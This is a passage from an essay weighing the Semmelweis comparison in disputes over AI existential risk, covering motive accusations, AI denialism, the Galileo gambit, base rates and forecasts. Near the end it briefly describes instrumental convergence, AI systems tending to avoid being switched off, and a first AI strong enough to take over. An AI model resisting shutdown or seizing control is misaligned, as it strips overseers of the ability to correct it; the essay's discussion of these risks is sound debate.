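Other critics look for a motive behind the warnings themselves. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives in 1953, after which "more research is needed" became the industry's answer to evidence that smoking was harmful. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. Yampolskiy used tobacco to explain why the AI industry would deny the danger, whereas Kayser-Bril uses it as a contrast to explain why the AI industry would advertise the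 danger. Both may be right about some companies, but we can't tell from either motive how dangerous AI is.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an article calling for an international ban, traces the fear to science fiction and objects that nobody can ban something that does not exist. Science fiction may well explain why the scenario is familiar, but the ban's supporters want it in place before anyone builds a superintelligence, so pointing out that none exists yet does not answer them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found accusations about motives on both sides. Six speakers said that complacency or denial was delaying work on AI safety, and one attributed the talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status.

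### People who think AI is unfairly doubted

AI enthusiasts who complain of denial usually mean that people underestimate what AI can do. In *The rise of AI denialism*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg disputes the claims that AI progress has stalled, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. His evidence is the speed of progress, including the leap in ability with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. He has been programming since 1982 and says no other technology in his lifetime has advanced as quickly. In his account, the establishment is society as a whole, which he thinks is in denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy".

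Rosenberg attacks scepticism about what AI can do, and he shares some of the warners' fears. He finds the prospect of superintelligent machines frightening and warns about it.

Mind Matters (2026) replied that Rosenberg had not named a single denier and that he treated a disagreement about technology as a psychological coping mechanism. The first objection is good because nobody can check whether an unnamed pundit has looked at the evidence. Rosenberg has been right so far that progress was not stalling, but the other two claims he attacked are separate from that one. Investors can overpay for a technology that works, as many did with the early internet, and people can still use a model that solves hard problems to fill the web with bad writing.

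In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk compares the present to the early Industrial Revolution, when the spinning jenny and the steam engine were already so productive that observers could have seen the disruption coming. He thinks too many people are in denial about a change just as large. The comparison can illustrate his forecast but gives little independent reason to believe it, because it starts from technology that did transform the world.

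Programmers have a more concrete version of the dispute because they can try the tools on their own work. Willison (2025) quotes an essay by the programmer Thomas Ptacek about friends he considers smarter than himself who believe AI is a fad like NFTs, digital collectibles whose prices soared and then collapsed. Ptacek says that extraordinarily talented people are doing work that AI already does better, "out of spite". In his account, the establishment is a group of experts who reject the evidence of working code out of resentment. An essay by Lockley from March 2026 is also about skilled developers who resist AI tools.

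A developer could answer that checking code takes time and that whoever approves it is responsible for its faults. Ptacek accepts the responsibility but points out that programmers have always had it, no matter who wrote the code. He answers the worry about blame better than the worry about time. Checking time depends on the tool and the project, and a developer can measure it without anyone having to judge whether the objection comes from spite.

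Some people who warn about AI worry that scepticism about its capabilities stops people from listening to their warnings. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, reported that the most common objection from students and passers-by was that AI would not be very powerful. The volunteer was responding to a forum post that compared such doubts to climate change denial and predicted that people who dislike AI would come to deny abilities it plainly has. The post's main example was Reddit users who dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated, though its author admitted that this was weak evidence. Another reader suggested that most of the public sees the people worried about extinction as the small group with a fringe belief.

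A separate dispute is about whether AI systems have inner experiences. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who dismiss what AI systems report about their inner states have built an "epistemic immune system", a set of individually reasonable objections that together protect a belief from any evidence. The paper alleges that these people habitually find a new objection whenever someone answers the last one, but it does not allege a personal motive. Legitimate sceptics, by contrast, say in advance what would change their minds.

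Sceptics mainly answer that a model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, and the paper accepts that this is a proper concern. The paper's demand that sceptics say in advance what evidence would settle the question is reasonable, but hard to meet because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. A sceptic who cannot name that evidence may just be reflecting the state of the field.

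## What the comparison can and cannot prove

People who compare a modern claim to Semmelweis's rarely spell out their argument. In full, it goes something like this:

1. Experts dismissed Semmelweis's claim.
2. Semmelweis was right.
3. Experts are dismissing the present claim for similar reasons.
4. So the present claim is probably right.

The first two premises are roughly true. Some of Vienna's leading physicians backed Semmelweis and several of his opponents gave reasons, but most obstetricians did not accept his theory. He was right that chlorine washing saved lives but wrong that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever. The third premise has to be defended each time someone makes the comparison. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they describe only one rejected idea that turned out to be largely right. Physicists were right to reject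 cold fusion, the supposed discovery in 1989 that a tabletop apparatus could produce nuclear energy, and the same logic applied to that case would imply that the present claim is probably false.

This way of arguing is usually called the Galileo gambit, or the Semmelweis gambit when Semmelweis is the example. The surgeon David Gorski answered it in Respectful Insolence's *The Galileo Gambit* (2005) with Michael Shermer's line that "heresy does not equal correctness". He has since come to prefer naming it after Semmelweis, because Galileo's main persecutor was the Church, not other scientists.

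The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro is more charitable. His paper *The Argument Form “Appeal to Galileo”* (2015) builds on the linguist Marianne Doury's study of about thirty French television debates, in which defenders of astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects often compared themselves to Galileo. He thinks hardly anyone believes that an idea is likely to be true just because experts reject it. In his view, people who appeal to Galileo are drawing an analogy that usually rests on other similarities besides rejection, and critics should check those similarities. He also takes from Doury a distinction between a strong conclusion, that we should accept the claim, and a moderate one, that we should suspend judgement instead of dismissing it.

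The moderate conclusion is much easier to defend, since the Vienna story shows that experts can be wrong with grave consequences. But a claim can get a fair hearing and still fail. In 1988 the journal *Nature* published experiments by the immunologist Jacques Benveniste, who reported that a substance still affected blood cells after he had diluted it until none of it could be left in the water. The editor was doubtful, but published the paper on the understanding that a team would then visit the laboratory. The effect disappeared once the researchers no longer knew which samples they were measuring. Benveniste never accepted this result and increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo.

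### The Great Barrington dispute

In October 2020, before Covid vaccines were available, Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta issued the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed that governments protect the people most at risk and let everyone else return to normal life and catch the virus, until enough people were immune to stop it spreading. Many public health officials harshly criticized the plan.

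Edward Livingston, a professor of surgery and former deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, later defended the three in *The Semmelweis Effect and The Great Barrington Declaration*, published in Sensible Medicine. He called Bhattacharya a modern-day Semmelweis. As evidence of the reflex, he quoted officials including Anthony Fauci, who had called the declaration "total nonsense", and Francis Collins, who had called it "a fringe component of epidemiology". Livingston argued that they should have handled Covid as they had handled AIDS, by learning how the virus spread and calming the public. He also cited other rejected innovators, such as Barry Marshall, who showed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and concluded that the declaration had been right. He conceded in a footnote that countless people have been ostracized for ideas without merit.

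Gorski replied on Science-Based Medicine, a site that criticizes medical pseudoscience. He mainly objected that Livingston had left out the declaration's central idea, reaching herd immunity through mass infection within three to six months. Scientists warned at the time that the plan would not work because immunity to coronaviruses fades and the viruses mutate, and later variants did reinfect people. Gorski also quoted another comment, in which Livingston said the immunity argument mattered less than the damage done by lockdowns. But even if lockdowns did great harm, mass infection could still have been a bad alternative.

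Gorski then went through the precedents. Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren reported their bacteria in 1983, and by 1992 several studies had confirmed the link with ulcers and treatment was changing, which is fast for medicine. Livingston had also cited the statistician Ronald Fisher, who disputed that smoking causes lung cancer. But by the late 1950s few other scientists still doubted it, so Fisher was a maverick who was wrong. Gorski argued more generally that most unorthodox ideas fail because they are false, and that people who use the gambit remember only the few that succeeded.

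He accepted that the reflex exists, that it can hold back new science and treatments, and that it is hard to say where reasonable scepticism stops and the reflex begins. He gave an example from the same pandemic, in which health authorities kept insisting that Covid spread through large droplets when it also spread through fine particles that travel further.

Gorski has the stronger argument about the declaration. Livingston used the outcome sense of the reflex, which requires the declaration to have been right, and he gave little evidence that it was. Livingston does have a point about the officials' language, since "total nonsense" is not a reason. But other critics gave reasons, so he cannot show that experts in general refused to examine the proposal. Gorski's reply also has weaknesses, such as dwelling on Bhattacharya's appearance at a conference with an anti-vaccine campaigner, which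 has no bearing on whether the plan would have worked.

### What a dismissal is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how much an expert's dismissal should lower our confidence in an idea, and how much we should raise it again if the expert turns out not to have examined the idea. Suppose 5% of contested ideas are true, and experts dismiss 60% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
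|---|---|---|---|
| Contested ideas | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Ideas that experts dismiss | 300 | 9,025 | 9,325 |

Of the 9,325 ideas that the experts dismiss, 300 are true, or about 3.2%. The experts in this example dismiss more than half of the true ideas, but their dismissal is still evidence against an idea because they dismiss false ideas at a higher rate.

Suppose experts judge 10,000 ideas, of which 500 are true, and dismiss ideas by reflex, without looking, so that they reject true and false ones equally often. If they reject 90% of each, they dismiss 450 true ideas and 8,550 false ones. A dismissed idea then has a 5% chance of being true, the same as before the experts dismissed it. So proving that experts dismissed a claim by reflex shows that their dismissal is not evidence against the claim, but it adds no evidence for it.

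A dismissal counts in favour of an idea only if experts reject true ideas more often than false ones. This could happen in a field where the truth was especially embarrassing, but it would need to be shown. Even then the effect might be small. If we swap the original rates, so that experts dismiss 95% of true ideas and 60% of false ones, the chance that a dismissed idea is true rises only to 7.7%.

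Nobody knows how often dismissed contrarians turn out to be right. The economist Robin Hanson, who holds many unusual views himself, writes in *how to be a usually right contrarian* that consensus beliefs tend to be correct and that betting against them usually fails. Lists of vindicated mavericks can't be used to estimate the rate, because they leave out everyone who was wrong. They also tend to overstate how much the mavericks were rejected. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list and found that only about a third fitted the story of a rejected maverick. Most of the others had met only brief doubt, been respected throughout, or belonged to a sizeable movement. Recognition took perhaps ten years on average.

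A dismissed idea can still deserve a probability above 5%. Semmelweis could point to a fall in deaths, so his claim deserved a much higher probability whether or not Klein treated him fairly.

### How far AI risk resembles Vienna

Semmelweis could count deaths before and after handwashing began, whereas people who warn of human extinction are forecasting something that has never happened. Sceptics raised this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises them for supporting an extraordinary claim with thought experiments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also finds little evidence in the book, and argues that developers have made AI models safer by correcting one generation after another. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears reply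 that this experience comes from systems too weak to take over, and that the methods might fail on the first system strong enough to do so, leaving no chance to try again.

That reply is coherent, but nobody can yet test it the way Semmelweis tested chlorine. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the same book, focuses on this uncertainty. It also shows up in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. These sceptics had agreed to discuss the question at length, so the gap is hard to attribute to a refusal to consider the warnings.

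Slowing AI could also require much greater sacrifices than handwashing did. A clinic could try chlorine washing for a few months and stop if it did nothing, so even doctors who doubted the theory had good reason to try it. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) argues that slowing AI would kill people whom drugs discovered with AI could have saved. Extinction would be incomparably worse, as the usual reply points out, but how much to give up to prevent it depends on how likely it is. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, or about one chance in 800, would justify a good deal of spending on safety research, though perhaps not a worldwide halt. People who warn about AI also ask for very different things, and outside audits are much closer to handwashing than a ban is.

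The popular story of Semmelweis as an outsider facing a united profession poorly describes people who warn about AI today. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, have warned of the danger for years. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated. Swoboda and colleagues point out that technology executives, academics and politicians signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By 2026 some governments had begun to act on such concerns.

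It is no longer accurate to say that experts dismiss the risk. Governments have still done far less than the most worried people want, company heads who talk about danger keep building AI, and the view that extinction is nearly certain remains a minority one. But Alexander already thought in 2017 that there was no scientific consensus against the risk. The support of some experts brings the comparison closer to the real Semmelweis, who had eminent allies, but it weakens the third premise, which assumes that the experts are on the other side.

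Semmelweis's colleagues could have checked his claim within months, but a forecast about superintelligence may take decades to prove wrong. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to overtake human intelligence in five to twenty years, so his timing could not be proved wrong until 2043. Precautions can also make a warning harder to test. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave the warning will credit the precautions and their critics will say there was never any danger. People still argue this way about the Y2K computer bug, which programmers spent years fixing before 2000 arrived without disaster.

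Scepticism about what AI can do is easier to test. In 2026, AI systems produced new results in mathematics, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting the company whose system found it.

Anyone who doubted that AI could do original mathematics can now read the proofs, with no need for an analogy to Semmelweis. What AI can do in a hospital or an office has to be tested separately. The proofs make one premise of the AI risk warnings, that machines will become extremely capable, easier to believe, but they don't show that AI is dangerous.

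### Arguments from past false alarms

Sceptics have their own historical comparison, in which the person giving the warning was wrong. Pessimists Archive compares Yudkowsky to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions would starve. The world's population has since more than doubled, and the famines he predicted did not happen. Fear of overpopulation still contributed to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, so acting on a false alarm can be cruel as well as expensive. But as an argument about AI, the comparison has the same fault as the Semmelweis gambit, because Ehrlich's mistake was about food. Pessimists Archive makes a better argument about AI itself when it objects that Yudkowsky relies too much on chess, a game with fixed rules that a computer can play against itself millions of times.

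Alexander addressed this kind of argument on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading a thread that compared fear of AI to old fears about coffee. He wrote that one false alarm proves nothing, because everybody already knew that some alarms are false. Listing more of them doesn't help much either, since someone else can list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To make the argument work, you would have to show that one kind of mistake is more common than the other, and he suspected that nobody had done this. How the examples were found also matters, because a person who looks for false alarms will find some, however rare they are.

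Alexander then noticed that he had accepted the same kind of argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against overconfidence, but on reflection he could not see why it was much better than the argument about coffee. The same objection applies to Semmelweis's story.

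*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency, reviewed 88 cases in which somebody claimed that governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. It confirmed only four as false alarms, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the artificial sweetener saccharin. About a third were real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

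People who compile lists of false alarms are often careless about what they include. Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored, but their figures can't show this. They started from a collection of alleged false alarms, not from all warnings, and counted a case only if a government had acted on it. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was false and frightened many parents.

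### How to recognize a reflex on either side

If historical parallels settle so little, it makes more sense to look at how people treat the argument itself, starting with whether they can state it in a form its supporters would accept. In the survey of AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as not being switched off. It is central to many warnings, and someone who doesn't know it can hardly have weighed them properly. But only about a tenth of the people invited took part, so the figure for the whole field could be quite different.

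The same survey found that the AI safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than other experts with the more difficult ideas in machine learning. Someone who warns about AI without understanding how engineers build it is poorly equipped to dismiss an engineer's objection. Swoboda and colleagues set a better example by restating three popular sceptical arguments as premises and conclusions before criticizing them. One is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation. A person can believe this and still think the risk of extinction is real, so insisting that the risk is real does not answer the argument.

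Both sides should also have to say what evidence would change their minds, preferably something that could happen in the next few years. Pessimists Archive reasonably asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong if the world had not ended, but it also announces that history will prove him wrong, without saying what would make it reconsider. Such evidence can be hard to find even for people who are willing to change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

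People on either side can also test their argument by asking whether they would accept it if it pointed the other way, as Alexander asked himself about Rutherford. A sceptic who discounts AI companies' warnings because fear might attract investors should also discount their reassurances, which might attract investors too. Someone who thinks a sceptic's salary explains the scepticism should ask whether a safety researcher's salary explains the researcher's concern.

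Nobody has time to examine every warning, and a busy expert can say that they have not looked into one. Calling a warning nonsense without examining it is a mistake, unless the expert, like the patent examiner, has strong evidence against every claim of that kind.
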